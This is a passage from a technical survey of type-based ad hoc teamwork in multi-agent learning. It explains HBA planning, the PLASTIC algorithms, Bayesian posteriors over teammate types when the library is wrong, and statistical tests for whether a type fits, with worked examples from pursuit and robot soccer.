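Types that learn by trial and error may meet the second condition, because they usually explore at first and become more predictable later. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with three learning types in a game with 100 states and 10 actions. The types' rate of random exploration fell from 0.7 to 0 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the payoffs ensured that they would eventually choose different actions.

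They also argue that designers should avoid overlap because very similar types waste memory and computing time. This is reasonable for near copies, but the passer and the shooter overlap a great deal and still call for different responses. For a library of such types, which always violates the conditions, the product posterior is the better choice as long as teammates keep their types.

Both posteriors treat each teammate separately, so they don't capture correlations between teammates. Suppose that in each round one of two forwards attacks while the other holds back, and their roles are assigned at random. Each attacks half the time, so the sum posterior assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur, in which both forwards do the same thing. The correlated posterior keeps a total for each combination of types. After every move, it adds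 to that total the product of the probabilities that the types in the combination gave to the teammates' actions. It comes to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two combinations that do occur.

The correlated posterior converges under the same two conditions as the sum posterior and can also learn independent types, but it needs many more totals. With ten types and three teammates, it needs 1,000 totals, compared with 30 for the sum posterior, and each additional teammate multiplies the correlated posterior's count by ten.

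Sum and correlated posteriors estimate how often each type has appeared over the whole game, which suits teammates that draw a new type every round. People are more likely to keep a habit for a while and then drop it. For the science exhibition, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reweighted the posterior over time so that their agent could quickly recognize a change of type. They report that it won at Rock-Paper-Scissors significantly more often than the human participants and an alternative algorithm did.

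### Planning over all types

That agent used Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, which chooses the action with the highest expected long-run return over all types in the library. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) explains that an agent might plan with ready-made types because general learning algorithms often take too long to find an effective policy or rely on prior coordination.

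HBA combines the Bayesian Nash equilibrium with Bellman's principle from control theory. In the equilibrium, which is Harsanyi's solution for games of incomplete information, every player maximizes its expected payoff over the other players' possible types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy apply this rule only to the ad hoc agent, because they see no good reason to assume that strangers are perfectly rational or reason about types themselves. The rule covers only the immediate payoff, so they add Bellman's principle, by which the value of a move includes the value of the best moves that can follow it.

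Let a be the agent's action, b the teammates' joint action, s the current state and H the history. The two parts of the calculation are

E(a | s, H) = Σ P(θ | H) Σ P(b | H, θ) Q(s, a, b, H)

Q(s, a, b, H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) [u(s, a, b) + γ max E(a′ | s′, H′)]

In the first line, the outer sum runs over the types and the inner sum over the teammates' possible actions. In the second, T is the probability of reaching the next state s′, u is the payoff, which depends on everyone's actions, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the agent's next action a′. The extended history H′ includes the moves just imagined, and the agent recomputes its posterior given H′. Each line uses the other, so evaluating them builds a tree of every possible continuation of the game.

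Because each branch has its own posterior, HBA accounts for what the agent would learn there. Suppose, with new numbers, that the soccer robot has two attacks left with a forward who is equally likely to be a passer or a shooter. If the robot waits for a rebound, both types shoot, and the attack yields 0.32 expected goals. If the robot runs into space, a passer passes 80% of the time and a shooter 20%. A pass then leads to a goal 50% of the time, and a shot with nobody waiting for the rebound 10% of the time. At even odds, running yields 0.30 expected goals, so in a single attack the robot should wait.

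But the robot learns nothing about the forward by waiting. After one run, it is 80% sure of the forward's type. If it saw a pass, it can run again for 0.372 expected goals, and if it saw a shot, it can wait for 0.32. A pass and a shot are equally likely, so running first yields 0.30 + 0.346 = 0.646 expected goals over two attacks, compared with 0.64 for waiting twice. Over ten attacks, one run followed by the better option each time yields 3.41 expected goals, compared with 3.20 for always waiting. HBA chooses to run first without needing a separate rule for exploration.

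This ability depends on the library and on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent plans only one attack ahead, it waits every time. If the library lacks the true type, the agent may not gain the information it expects. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that explicit exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries an action that doesn't look best, may still be worthwhile then.

The types also let HBA anticipate how its own moves will affect others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report that HBA influenced what its human opponents expected of it, so that both ended up cooperating. Barrett and colleagues measure this kind of influence by comparing the teammates' probable next moves after each of the agent's possible actions. The result is 0 if the agent's action makes no difference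 and 1 if each action leads to entirely different moves. It is about 0.80 for the pursuit teams on the 20 × 20 grid, 0.26 for the small version of half field offense and 0.51 for the full one. An agent that treated its pursuit teammates as moving obstacles would therefore ignore a large effect of its own actions, though the measure covers only the next step.

In level-based foraging, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that HBA with just a few hand-written types completed tasks more reliably and earned more for the time it took than three algorithms that learn during play. HBA had one advantage in this comparison, since its types gave it knowledge that the other algorithms had to learn.

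The main obstacle is that the computation needed for the full calculation grows exponentially with the planning depth, and faster with more players or actions. In the pursuit game, four predators and a prey with five moves each have 3,125 joint moves at every step and about 30 billion sequences over three steps. Designers can stop at a fixed depth, as Albrecht and colleagues did in their 78 two-player games, or examine only a sample of the possible futures.

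### Tree search with sampled types

PLASTIC-Model, one of the two versions of PLASTIC, chooses actions by sampling, using a search method called Upper Confidence bounds for Trees (UCT). Before each move, the agent simulates many continuations of the game, called rollouts, and averages the returns that followed each action in each state. UCT favors actions with high averages but also gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Most rollouts therefore explore promising lines of play. The agent can stop and act on its current averages whenever time runs out.

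To simulate its teammates in a rollout, the agent draws a type from its posterior and uses it until the rollout ends. If the posterior is 0.78 for "passer" and 0.22 for "shooter", about 780 of 1,000 rollouts simulate a passer. Barrett and colleagues considered drawing a new type at every simulated step, but the simulated team could then reach positions that no type in the library would produce. For example, a predator might follow the greedy type's route, switch to the teammate-aware type's, and end up somewhere neither would go.

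To save time, PLASTIC-Model also pools rollout results across teammate types. Ideally, it would keep separate averages for each type, but this would take many more rollouts. If rollouts reach a position mostly with greedy teammates, the position's average mostly reflects greedy teammates, so the search still captures some of what the agent would learn on the way there. It probably captures less than HBA, which computes a new posterior for each history.

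With correct models and enough rollouts, UCT converges to the best possible policy for the agent. The number of rollouts this takes can be exponential, so Barrett and colleagues tested how much the agent loses when it stops early. They told it exactly which hand-written predators it was playing with, which removes the problem of inferring the type and leaves only the planning. The score was the number of times the team caught the prey in 500 steps on a 5 × 5 grid, averaged over 1,000 trials:

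| Ad hoc agent | Greedy teammates | Teammate-aware teammates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact planning | 92.82 | 81.04 |
| Tree search | 91.68 | 80.45 |
| Copying the teammates' behavior | 67.77 | 63.88 |

The exact planner used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every action in every state until the values stop changing. This took about 12 hours on a university computing cluster, while tree search needed less than 10 seconds for an entire 500-step episode. Value iteration has to run only once for each kind of teammate, but it would take more than 4,000 episodes for tree search to use as much total time. The exact planner performed about 1% better than tree search.

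Copying does much worse than tree search, even though it gives the team a fourth member that behaves like the others. Greedy predators ignore one another, and adding one more makes this problem worse, while a planner can work around them. Tree search's advantage was larger on the 20 × 20 grid. With greedy predators that sometimes take a longer route, tree search led to 15.07 captures and copying to 6.12. With predators that keep changing their destination, tree search led to 14.47 captures and copying to 2.60.

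Exact planning was impossible on the large grid, which has about 10¹³ states, a million times as many as the small one. The 12-hour calculation also assumed a known teammate. An agent unsure of the type would also have to plan for changes in its posterior over types, so the comparison understates the case for an approximate method even on the small grid.

Barrett and colleagues then gave the agent all four hand-written types with equal priors, without telling it which type its teammates were. The agent used polynomial weights to tell the types apart and did only slightly worse than when it knew the type in advance. With so few types to choose from, it lost much less by having to infer the type than it gained from planning. The loss was statistically significant for three of the four teammate types on the 5 × 5 grid, one on the 10 × 10 grid and two on the 20 × 20 grid.

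### Following a stored policy

PLASTIC-Policy, the version that Barrett and Stone introduced for half field offense, does most of its work before the game. For each past team, the agent plays 100,000 games in which it tries out different actions. It stores every experience as a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A win earns 1,000 points, a loss costs 1,000, and each time step costs one more. The agent then learns a policy from these records with fitted Q iteration, which goes through them again and again and applies

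Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

All values start at zero, so the first pass records only immediate rewards, and each further pass carries those rewards back by one more action. Since no two soccer positions are exactly alike, the method estimates Q from features such as the open angle to the goal or the distance to the nearest opponent. In the full version, the agent has six actions when it has the ball: a shot, two kinds of dribble and a pass to each of its three teammates. Without the ball it has seven, such as moving toward the goal or away from the nearest opponent.

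A stored policy specifies what the agent should do with a team but doesn't help it recognize that team. PLASTIC-Policy cannot compare actions directly, because the agent sees only where its teammates end up. It therefore uses its records to estimate how likely a past team would have been to produce the movement it has just seen:

1. The agent notes the state before and after the latest step.
2. For each past team, it finds the recorded state closest to the one before the step and looks up what happened next in that game.
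3. It compares this recorded outcome with the one it has just seen, one component at a time, and asks how likely each difference would be if it were only random noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 for distances and 40 degrees for directions.
4. It multiplies these probabilities and uses the result in the polynomial-weights update.

The third step can produce low figures for every team. If an exact match counts as 1, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.61, and three such differences together count as 0.22. Two positions that are close on the field can also lead to different decisions, for example when a defender is just within reach in one and just out of reach in the other. Polynomial weights keep a few bad matches from eliminating the right team, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when bad matches are frequent.

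At each step, the agent follows the policy for the most probable team. Its teammates keep moving whichever policy it follows, so the agent can use their moves to correct a wrong choice. Without that evidence, it could get stuck on the wrong policy.

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Policy with seven RoboCup teams, all in its library. In both versions of the game, it matched the performance of an agent that knew the correct team by the end of a 25-game series. The correct team usually took more than 15 games to reach a probability of 90%, but PLASTIC-Policy only needs to rank that team first to pick the right policy, and it did so 90% of the time after five games.

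One baseline for PLASTIC-Policy was a bandit algorithm, which tries the seven policies and tracks how often each leads to a goal. Another was a single policy learned from all seven teams' data. In the small version of the game, the bandit needed about 1,750 games to match the single policy and about 10,000 to reach a scoring rate of 41.8%. In the full version, it took 12,000 games to overtake the single policy. The bandit gets only one noisy result per game, while PLASTIC-Policy learns from every movement.

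An agent that follows the most probable team can choose a worse action than one that averages over types. In the introductory soccer example, running into space leads to a goal 40% of the time with a passer and 10% with a shooter, while waiting leads to one 20% and 40% of the time. If the robot thinks the forward is a passer with probability 0.55 and acts on the most probable type, it runs, which yields 0.265 expected goals. Waiting would yield 0.29. The two rules disagree whenever the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, a range that an agent with clear evidence soon leaves. The difference would matter more in a game where one early mistake does serious harm. PLASTIC-Policy also never chooses an action to find out which team it is playing with.

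### When to plan and when to store policies

Planning needs an accurate model of the game and time to search before each move. The pursuit game allows both, since its rules are simple and only collisions and the prey's movements are random. In simulated soccer, a player has to act every tenth of a second, leaving little time to search. A planner with an inaccurate model may also choose moves that work in the model but not in the game. A policy learned from actual games is less prone to this error because its values come from real outcomes. Stored policies are therefore usually better in large, noisy games where the agent has to act fast.

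They are a good choice only if the designer can collect enough games with each team. Collecting 100,000 games per team was possible because half field offense is a simulation and the RoboCup teams publish their programs. A designer of rescue robots could hardly collect that much data with each team.

Planning is preferable when teams are mixed, because each stored policy covers only one combination of teammates. It is also preferable when the agent keeps revising its models of its teammates. If the agent revises a model halfway through a game, PLASTIC-Model can use the new version at the next move, but PLASTIC-Policy first has to learn a new policy.

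## What happens when the teammate is not in the library

A library of a few dozen types will rarely contain a stranger's exact behavior. Even when it does, the stranger may play in a team that mixes several behaviors, change its behavior during the game, or pursue a goal the designer never considered. An agent that plans with the wrong types may still do well, but it may also become increasingly confident in a type that leads it to the wrong action.

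### Kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is a teammate that follows a rule nobody wrote down or recorded, such as the forward that shoots when free and passes when a defender closes in. "Passer" and "shooter" each describe this player well part of the time, so the robot's predictions seem accurate until the situation on the field changes.

A team can also be missing from the library even if the library includes every member's type. In one of their pursuit tests, Barrett and colleagues told the agent that its three teammates all followed the same hand-written rule. There were four rules, so there were four possible teams. If each teammate could follow any rule, there would be 20 possible teams, and the agent would be unprepared for 16 of them. Suppose two teammates are greedy and one is teammate-aware. Bayesian updating would soon rule out both types, because at least one teammate would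 depart from each rule. Only the random types would remain, and they describe none of the three teammates. An agent can avoid this problem by keeping a separate posterior for each teammate, but PLASTIC-Policy still has it because it stores one policy per team.

A change of behavior causes trouble because the standard posterior gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Suppose a forward plays like the passer in the introductory example for 50 moves and then starts to play like the shooter. The library contains both types, but not a player that switches between them. After the switch, the robot needs about 55 more moves on average just to return to even odds. Barrett and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that teammates react to the agent's immediate actions but don't learn over time.

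Finally, the teammate may want something else. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, point out that most research on ad hoc teamwork gives all agents the same reward, although the definition of the problem allows rewards to differ. In their version of level-based foraging, the food consists of apples, oranges and plums, and each player earns a reward for only some of it. Both players have level 1, so they have to work together to collect any level-2 fruit. The goals worth pursuing are

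worthwhile = ego ∩ (teammates ∪ solo)

where "ego" is the set of goals that reward the ad hoc agent, "teammates" the set that rewards at least one teammate, and "solo" the set that one agent can achieve alone. If the agent wants apples and oranges and its teammate wants oranges and plums, a level-2 orange is worthwhile. A level-2 apple is not, because the teammate has no reason to help collect it.

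Taylor-Davies and colleagues call it over-collaborative to go for the level-2 apple, and under-collaborative to ignore the level-2 orange. The losses from these errors are easy to compare in their other game, cooperative reaching, where two agents move on a grid with a reward tile in each corner and another in the center. A corner gives 1 to an agent that wants it, but only if both agents go there. The center gives 0.2 and needs only one agent. An agent that reaches any of these tiles has to stay. If it goes to a corner and its teammate never comes, it loses the 0.2 it could have had in the center. If it settles for the center when its teammate would have joined it in a corner it wants, it loses 0.8. Going to that corner has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the teammate will join it is above 20%.

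A type-based agent does not need to know its teammate's goals if it can predict the teammate's actions. But a designer who assumes that the teammate shares the agent's goals is likely to write only types that come and help. The posterior can then shift only among these types, and all of them predict that the teammate will come to the corner.

GRILL, the agent that Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose, has no such library. It learns how to reach each goal by imitating recorded play, since the way to an orange is the same for everyone, and it learns which goal to choose by trial and error. In both games it earned higher returns than three other learning methods, and its choices depended more than theirs on how far the two agents' goals overlapped. Some of this success may depend on how much the agent could see. It received a noisy signal of its teammate's goals, and at the usual noise level,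 reading each signal as a plain yes or no would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Training GRILL to predict the teammate's actions as well helped more when it could observe less about those goals. All the tests used a single teammate.

### Growing confidence in the closest type

When no type is right, one might expect the posterior to stay undecided. Instead, it usually becomes more and more certain. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, that with independent observations the posterior concentrates on the model closest to the truth. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence:

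KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the true probability of action a and q(a) the probability the type gives it. The divergence is zero for a perfect match and large when the type gives a low probability to something the teammate often does.

Each observed action a adds log [A(a) / B(a)] to the log-odds of type A over type B, where A(a) and B(a) are the probabilities the two types gave to that action. The average of this term is KL(p ‖ B) − KL(p ‖ A), where p is the teammate's true action distribution. If A is even slightly closer to p, the average is positive and the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of observations. The growth rate depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so confidence can grow as fast when both types are poor models of the teammate as when both are good.

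In an invented example, a teammate goes left with probability 0.6, independently each round. The agent's library contains two types with equal priors. Each round, the agent can join the teammate or stay safe. Joining gives a reward of 1 if the teammate goes left and −3 otherwise, while staying safe gives 0.2.

| | Teammate | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of going left | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
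| Divergence from the teammate | 0 | 0.311 | 0.382 |
| Expected payoff of joining | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| Better action | stay safe | join | stay safe |

The log-odds in favor of type A rise by an average of 0.071 nats (natural-log units) per observation. After 100 observations, they are expected to reach about 7.1, equivalent to a 99.9% belief in type A. A coin toss would have a divergence of only 0.020, so the agent is almost certain of a type that predicts the teammate much worse than a coin toss would.

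Planning with type A also leads the agent to the wrong action. Joining is better than staying safe only if the teammate goes left more than 80% of the time. The true figure is 60%, so the agent should stay safe. It would join if it relied on type A's 90%, but stay safe if it relied on type B's 20%. Type B is the worse predictor but leads to the better action, because the divergence doesn't depend on the payoffs.

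An agent that averages over its posterior does well at first. At even odds, it expects the teammate to go left 55% of the time, so it stays safe. It starts joining once its belief in type A exceeds about 86%, which takes about 25 observations at the average rate. From then on it loses 0.6 per round instead of earning 0.2, so in this game watching the teammate longer makes the agent do worse.

Individual games vary widely around this average. Each move to the left multiplies the odds of type A by 4.5, and each move to the right divides them by 8. If the teammate goes left 60 times out of 100, the agent assigns type A a probability of 99.9%, but if the teammate goes left 55 times, the agent assigns type B an even higher probability. Bayes' rule gives type A the higher probability in about 62% of games after 100 observations and in about 90% after 1,000. In more than three quarters of the 100-observation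 games, the agent assigns over 99% probability to one of the two types, even though neither matches the teammate.

Polynomial weights do worse than Bayes' rule here. With η = 0.5, a move to the left multiplies the odds of type A by about 1.58 and a move to the right divides them by about 1.64. Type A still gains on average, and chance affects the result less, so after 100 observations the agent wrongly joins in about 91% of games, compared with 62% under Bayes' rule. The gentler update keeps a few surprising moves from eliminating a useful type, but in this example those moves would have kept the agent from wrongly joining.

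The invented teammate ignores the agent, so its closest type is easy to define. Real teammates respond to the agent, so their closest type can depend on how the agent behaves. The forward that shoots only when free will mostly look like a shooter if the robot's runs draw defenders away from it, and mostly like a passer if the robot stays back and the defenders press the forward.

### When a wrong library still completes the task

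In the invented game, every wrong guess loses 3 points. Many tasks penalize mistakes less. Albrecht and colleagues asked when an agent can complete its task even though its types are wrong. They compared two agents that plan with HBA: an informed agent, which always knows the other players' current and future types, and an ordinary agent, which relies on its library and posterior. Both earn 1 for reaching a final state and 0 otherwise.

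In one example, the other player alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent's task is to match that player's action once. The library holds a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half of the player's moves correctly. But both happen to predict "right" for the second round, so the agent completes the task by then, whatever its posterior over the types.

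Now suppose the library's only type alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The agent follows this prediction and chooses the wrong action in every round, each time expecting to finish. If the agent replaces each zero probability with a small positive one, its posterior for this type stays at 1 because the library contains no other type. Albrecht and colleagues call such a library critical. It can lead the agent into a set of states that it never leaves, where it expects to be able to complete the task and could do so, but never chooses the actions that would complete it.

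They prove four guarantees, from weakest to strongest. The conditions in the table are sufficient for each, but the agent might succeed without them.

| What the ordinary agent achieves | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Some chance of finishing, if the informed agent has one | The library is not critical, and every action the agent picks has a real chance of leading to the finish |
| Certainty of finishing, if the informed agent is certain to finish | The library is not critical, and the agent moves only to states the informed agent might also move to |
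| The same probability of finishing | The library is not critical, and the agent picks only actions the informed agent might also pick |
| The same probability of finishing within any given number of steps | The two agents' games are bisimilar |

The third guarantee is exact only if the agents value a late finish as much as an early one. If they prefer to finish early, the informed agent may choose a faster route with a lower chance of success, and the theorem then gives only a range for the ordinary agent's probability.

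Two games are bisimilar if their states can be grouped so that no group mixes final and non-final states, and both games move between the groups with the same probabilities. The agent and the informed agent may still choose different actions and pass through different states. For example, if two routes to the prey are equally long and equally reliable, the agent loses nothing by taking one when the informed agent would take the other.

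None of the conditions requires the types to predict well. Their errors matter only if they change the agent's actions in ways that affect the task. A library of crude types can therefore be good enough, but a designer still has to find out whether a particular library is. Efficient algorithms can check for bisimilarity, but they need the other players' true types, so a designer can run them for teammates whose programs are available but not for strangers. The guarantees also cover only whether and when the agent finishes, so they do not limit losses along the way, such as the 3 points for joining at the wrong time.

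As a practical safeguard, Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a model to the library that learns from the other player's moves. If this model is guaranteed to learn the true behavior, the rest of the library eventually stops being critical, though a short game may end before then.

### PLASTIC with teammates inside and outside the library

The pursuit game is forgiving, because predators that fail to surround the prey can keep chasing it. This makes it a relatively easy setting for an agent with wrong models. When Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model there with the 29 students' teams, the agents ranked as follows, from most captures to fewest:

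| What the ad hoc agent had | Was the current team in the library? |
| --- | --- |
| The team's true program | Yes |
| One model, learned from the current team | Yes |
| 29 learned models, including the current team's | Yes |
| 28 learned models, excluding the current team's | No |
| A copy of the student's own predator | No library |

Only the step from 29 models to 28 isolates what the agent loses when its teammate is outside the library. Barrett and colleagues describe the loss at each step as small, and all the losses are statistically significant. But with 1,000 trials per agent, even a slight difference can be significant, so significance is weak evidence of how much each step matters.

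The agent with 28 models could still draw on many programs from the same class. The earlier test with four hand-written types was harder in this respect, because the researchers had written the library and the students had written the teammates. No current team was in the library, yet the agent made 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 for the copy.

Some of that lead probably comes from planning rather than from the types. Barrett and colleagues could have separated the two effects by adding an agent that plans the same way but assumes its teammates move at random. If that agent had also made about 13 captures, the hand-written types would have added little.

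The agent also used its 29 models with teams from the other class, which were not in the library either. It again did well, though not as well as an agent that knew the true programs. This test did not include an agent with learned models of the current teams, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the teams being outside the library and how much from imperfect learning.

The two sets of teams also differed in strength. Of the 41 student teams from the other class, the researchers kept only the 12 best, all of which could catch the prey on a 5 × 5 grid in fewer than 15 steps on average. From the class of 31 that supplied the models, they removed only two teams, one that never caught the prey and one that took too long to compute its moves. The agent therefore learned from a broad range of players, but the unfamiliar teammates it was tested with were all strong, so it is unclear how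 it would do with weak programs from another source.

### How much the student teams had in common

PLASTIC relies on new teammates resembling old ones. Barrett and colleagues emphasize that they assumed this similarity but did not enforce it. This strengthens their tests, since nobody wrote the student teams to suit the algorithm.

But the two classes shared an assignment and an instructor, Sarit Kraus, who also co-wrote the paper. Each class also received directions and a software architecture, and the later class got versions improved with lessons from the earlier one. The more than 40 programs therefore came from essentially one course. Excluding a team's own model from the library tests how well the agent works with another student's program from this course, while a rescue robot would have to work with machines from laboratories that share no instructor or code.

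Some of the similarity probably comes from the game itself, since any competent predator has to approach the prey and occupy a free cell next to it, no matter who wrote its program. The test with hand-written types partly supports this explanation, because the researchers' rules were useful with teammates from a different source.

The prediction scores support the opposite conclusion, since models learned from other students predicted the class of 29 much better than the hand-written types did. But the size of the library may explain part of this difference, because an agent with 28 models has more chances to find a good match than one with four. A library of 28 programs from another university would help separate these explanations.

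Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that PLASTIC may perform arbitrarily badly if new teammates are far enough from the old ones. This did not happen in their experiments with students from two workshops, which is useful evidence but gives little indication of how far a teammate can depart from the library before the agent becomes a burden to the team.

### Robot soccer with seven known teams

All seven RoboCup teams that Barrett and Stone used in half field offense were in the agent's library, so those results do not test how the agent performs with a teammate outside it. This is easy to miss because the abstract of *Making Friends on the Fly* describes them as "7 previously unknown teams".

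In some tests, the library included the agent's current team, but the agent was not told which team it had joined. In the pursuit tests with 28 models or four hand-written types, the current team was missing from the library. Both kinds of result appear in the same paper as evidence of cooperation with unknown teammates.

As a test of recognition, the soccer experiment was successful. In the small version of the game, PLASTIC-Policy scored significantly more often than both a single policy learned from all seven teams and a bandit algorithm, in every game of the 25-game series. In the full version it did so from the third game on. Barrett and Stone also measured how often each team scored with no ad hoc agent at all, which helps to put the other scoring rates in perspective:

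| Strategy | Two attackers, two defenders | Four attackers, five defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ad hoc agent, one attacker short | 19.0% | 29.0% |
| Bandit after 100 games | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| Single policy for all teams | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Bandit after 10,000 games (small) or 20,000 (full) | 41.8% | 35.7% |

In the small version, a player that used a single policy regardless of its teammate doubled the scoring rate. The bandit, which chose among specialized policies, added another 3.6 percentage points after 10,000 games. In the full version, the single policy raised the short-handed team's scoring rate by 6 percentage points, and the bandit added only 0.7 more. Most of the agent's contribution in these games therefore does not depend on recognizing its teammates.

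With an unfamiliar team, specialized policies could help less, or even leave the agent worse off than the single policy would. Choosing one of the seven policies at random did worse than every other strategy that included an ad hoc agent, including the single policy. If a new team resembles none of the teams the policies were specialized for, PLASTIC-Policy still follows whichever policy it ranks first, and that policy may suit the team no better than one chosen at random.

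Barrett and Stone could have tested this without any new training. The agent learned a separate policy for each team, so they could have removed the current team's policy and records and rerun the same games using only those from the other six. Even this test might have overstated how well the agent plays with unfamiliar teams, because many teams in the league build on agent2d, a code release that was itself one of the seven teams.

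## Noticing that no type fits, and recovering

Suppose the soccer robot's library holds two types, and each gives a probability of only 0.1 to every action the forward takes. Bayes' rule multiplies both types' probabilities by 0.1 and rescales them, so equal probabilities stay equal. The posterior would be the same if both types had given 0.9 each time, because rescaling cancels any factor the types share. The posterior therefore ranks the types without showing whether any of them predicts the forward well. If one type predicts slightly better than the other, the agent becomes confident in it even though both predict badly, as in the game of joining or staying safe.

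The agent could check the probabilities before rescaling them, but it needs a standard that allows for how random each type is. After ten moves, each bad type has given the forward's actions a joint probability of one in ten billion. A low probability alone doesn't prove that a type is wrong. If a teammate chooses at random among five moves, its true type gives ten of its actions a joint probability of about one in ten million.

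An extra type that treats all actions as equally likely gives the agent a baseline for judging the other types and takes little compute. In the joining game, this type is much closer to the teammate's true behavior than type A is, so the agent soon considers it more probable. The agent then expects the teammate to go left half the time and correctly stays safe. However, this baseline only helps the agent detect types that predict worse than random guessing.

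In Dodampegama and Sridharan's proposal, the agent tracks how often each model correctly predicts the teammate's action and keeps using a model while that share stays above a threshold. If every known model falls below the threshold, the agent may need to learn a new one. The right threshold is hard to choose because some teammates are unpredictable. If a forward goes left 60% of the time, even a perfect model can predict its direction correctly only 60% of the time.

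### Testing whether a type is true

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, replace the fixed threshold with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the teammate's true behavior is exactly the type under test. After each move, the agent does the following:

1. It records the teammate's action and the probabilities that the type gave to all possible actions in that situation.
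2. It scores the whole record with one or more score functions, which give higher scores when the actions fit the type better.
3. It draws actions from the type for the same situations, for example 50 times over. This produces 50 simulated histories for which the null hypothesis is true, and the agent scores them in the same way.
4. It fits a curve to the simulated scores and finds the height of the curve at the real score. This height divided by the height of the peak serves as the p-value, and the agent rejects the type if the result is below 0.01.

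Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the problem with five moves in a game with three actions. Their first score function divides the probability of the observed action by the probability of the type's most likely action, then averages the results:

| Move | Type's probabilities for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Teammate's action | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
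| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.47. A teammate that followed the type would score 0.81 on average, and 0.47 or less only about 0.3% of the time. These five moves are therefore strong evidence against the type, even though the type gave every observed action a nonzero probability.

The full test statistic is slightly more complicated:

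T = (1/t) Σ [z(actions up to move τ) − z(reference up to move τ)]

where z is the score function, the sum runs over all moves τ up to the current move t, and the reference is one further simulated history. The agent subtracts the same reference from the real and the simulated scores, so it shifts them all equally. With several score functions, the agent averages their differences.

The curve has to be flexible because the distribution of simulated scores is often lopsided early in the game. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use the skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter for lopsidedness. They prove that the fluctuations of T eventually follow an ordinary normal distribution if the score functions are bounded. The height of a normal curve falls to 1% of its peak about three standard deviations from the center, and a teammate that matches the type produces a value farther out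 only about 0.24% of the time. With a well-fitted curve, a single test therefore rejects a correct type less often than a significance level of 0.01 suggests. If the type is deterministic, the agent doesn't need statistics, because a single deviating move rules the type out.

### What the score functions and experiments show

A score function is consistent if the true type gets the highest expected score, and perfect if no other type can equal that score. Nobody knows of a score function that is perfect in general, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine three imperfect ones. One compares the probability the type assigns to the observed action with the probabilities it assigns to actions sampled from it. Another compares how often the teammate has taken each action overall with the average probability the type assigns to that action.

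A designer can still miss an important difference with all three scores. Suppose the forward shoots when free and passes when a defender closes in, and each situation occurs half the time. The type under test shoots or passes with equal probability, so the first two scores are at their maximum whatever the forward does. The third is also near its maximum, because the forward shoots about half the time overall. Counting shots separately for free and marked positions would expose the difference, but the designer has to suspect that marking matters.

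In the first set of experiments, the players followed sequences of random probabilities and ignored one another. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 games of 10,000 moves, testing the true behavior in half and a different one in the rest. They defined accuracy as the share of moves at which the agent correctly kept a true type or rejected a false one. Accuracy was often close to 100%, whether players had 2, 10 or 20 actions. The third score function by itself did very poorly with false types, because these random behaviors all use each action equally often in the long run. Adding either of the other two score functions solved this, but the second took many more moves when there were many actions. Fifty simulated histories worked as well as 100, and with ten the average accuracy was still 90%. Each test took less than 10 milliseconds.

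The second set used the 78 two-player games from the study of priors, with players that react to each other. The agent usually kept true types, but its accuracy in rejecting false ones was mixed. A generated decision tree chooses its action based on the other player's past moves, so if the agent's play never leads to the branches where the true and hypothesized trees differ, no score function can distinguish them. Accuracy rose significantly when the agent acted at random, especially for decision trees. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

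Many of these missed errors are harmless at first. A type that is wrong only about situations that never arise predicts every move correctly. The error begins to matter when the agent changes its own play and brings those situations about. Random probing would reveal the error earlier, but each random move may lower the team's return.

False alarms are harder to judge from these results. With 99% accuracy over 10,000 moves, an agent could still reject the true type 100 times, and if it dropped its library at the first rejection, it would play the rest of the game without it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest acting on rejections only when they persist. Raising the significance level to 0.05 increased false alarms by a few percentage points and reduced missed errors by a similar amount. A larger library doesn't increase false alarms, because the agent must reject every type, including the true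 one, before it concludes that none fits. It does give the agent more chances to keep a wrong type.

A correct rejection may also be unhelpful, because after enough moves the test can reject a type for a very small error. It would presumably have rejected all four hand-written pursuit rules as models of the students' predators, yet planning with those rules worked well. A designer therefore also needs to know how far a type is from the truth. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured whether the test's decisions were correct, but not whether agents earned more by acting on them.

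### Measuring how much the agent knows

The prediction scores that Barrett and colleagues reported for the pursuit game come from a measure of this distance. It compares three probability distributions over a teammate's next action: the true one T, the agent's prediction P, and the uniform distribution U, which stands for knowing nothing. If P is closer to T than U is, the score is

K = 1 − JS(T, P) / JS(T, U)

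and otherwise it is

K = −JS(P, U) / JS(U, point)

where "point" is a distribution that puts all its probability on one action. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

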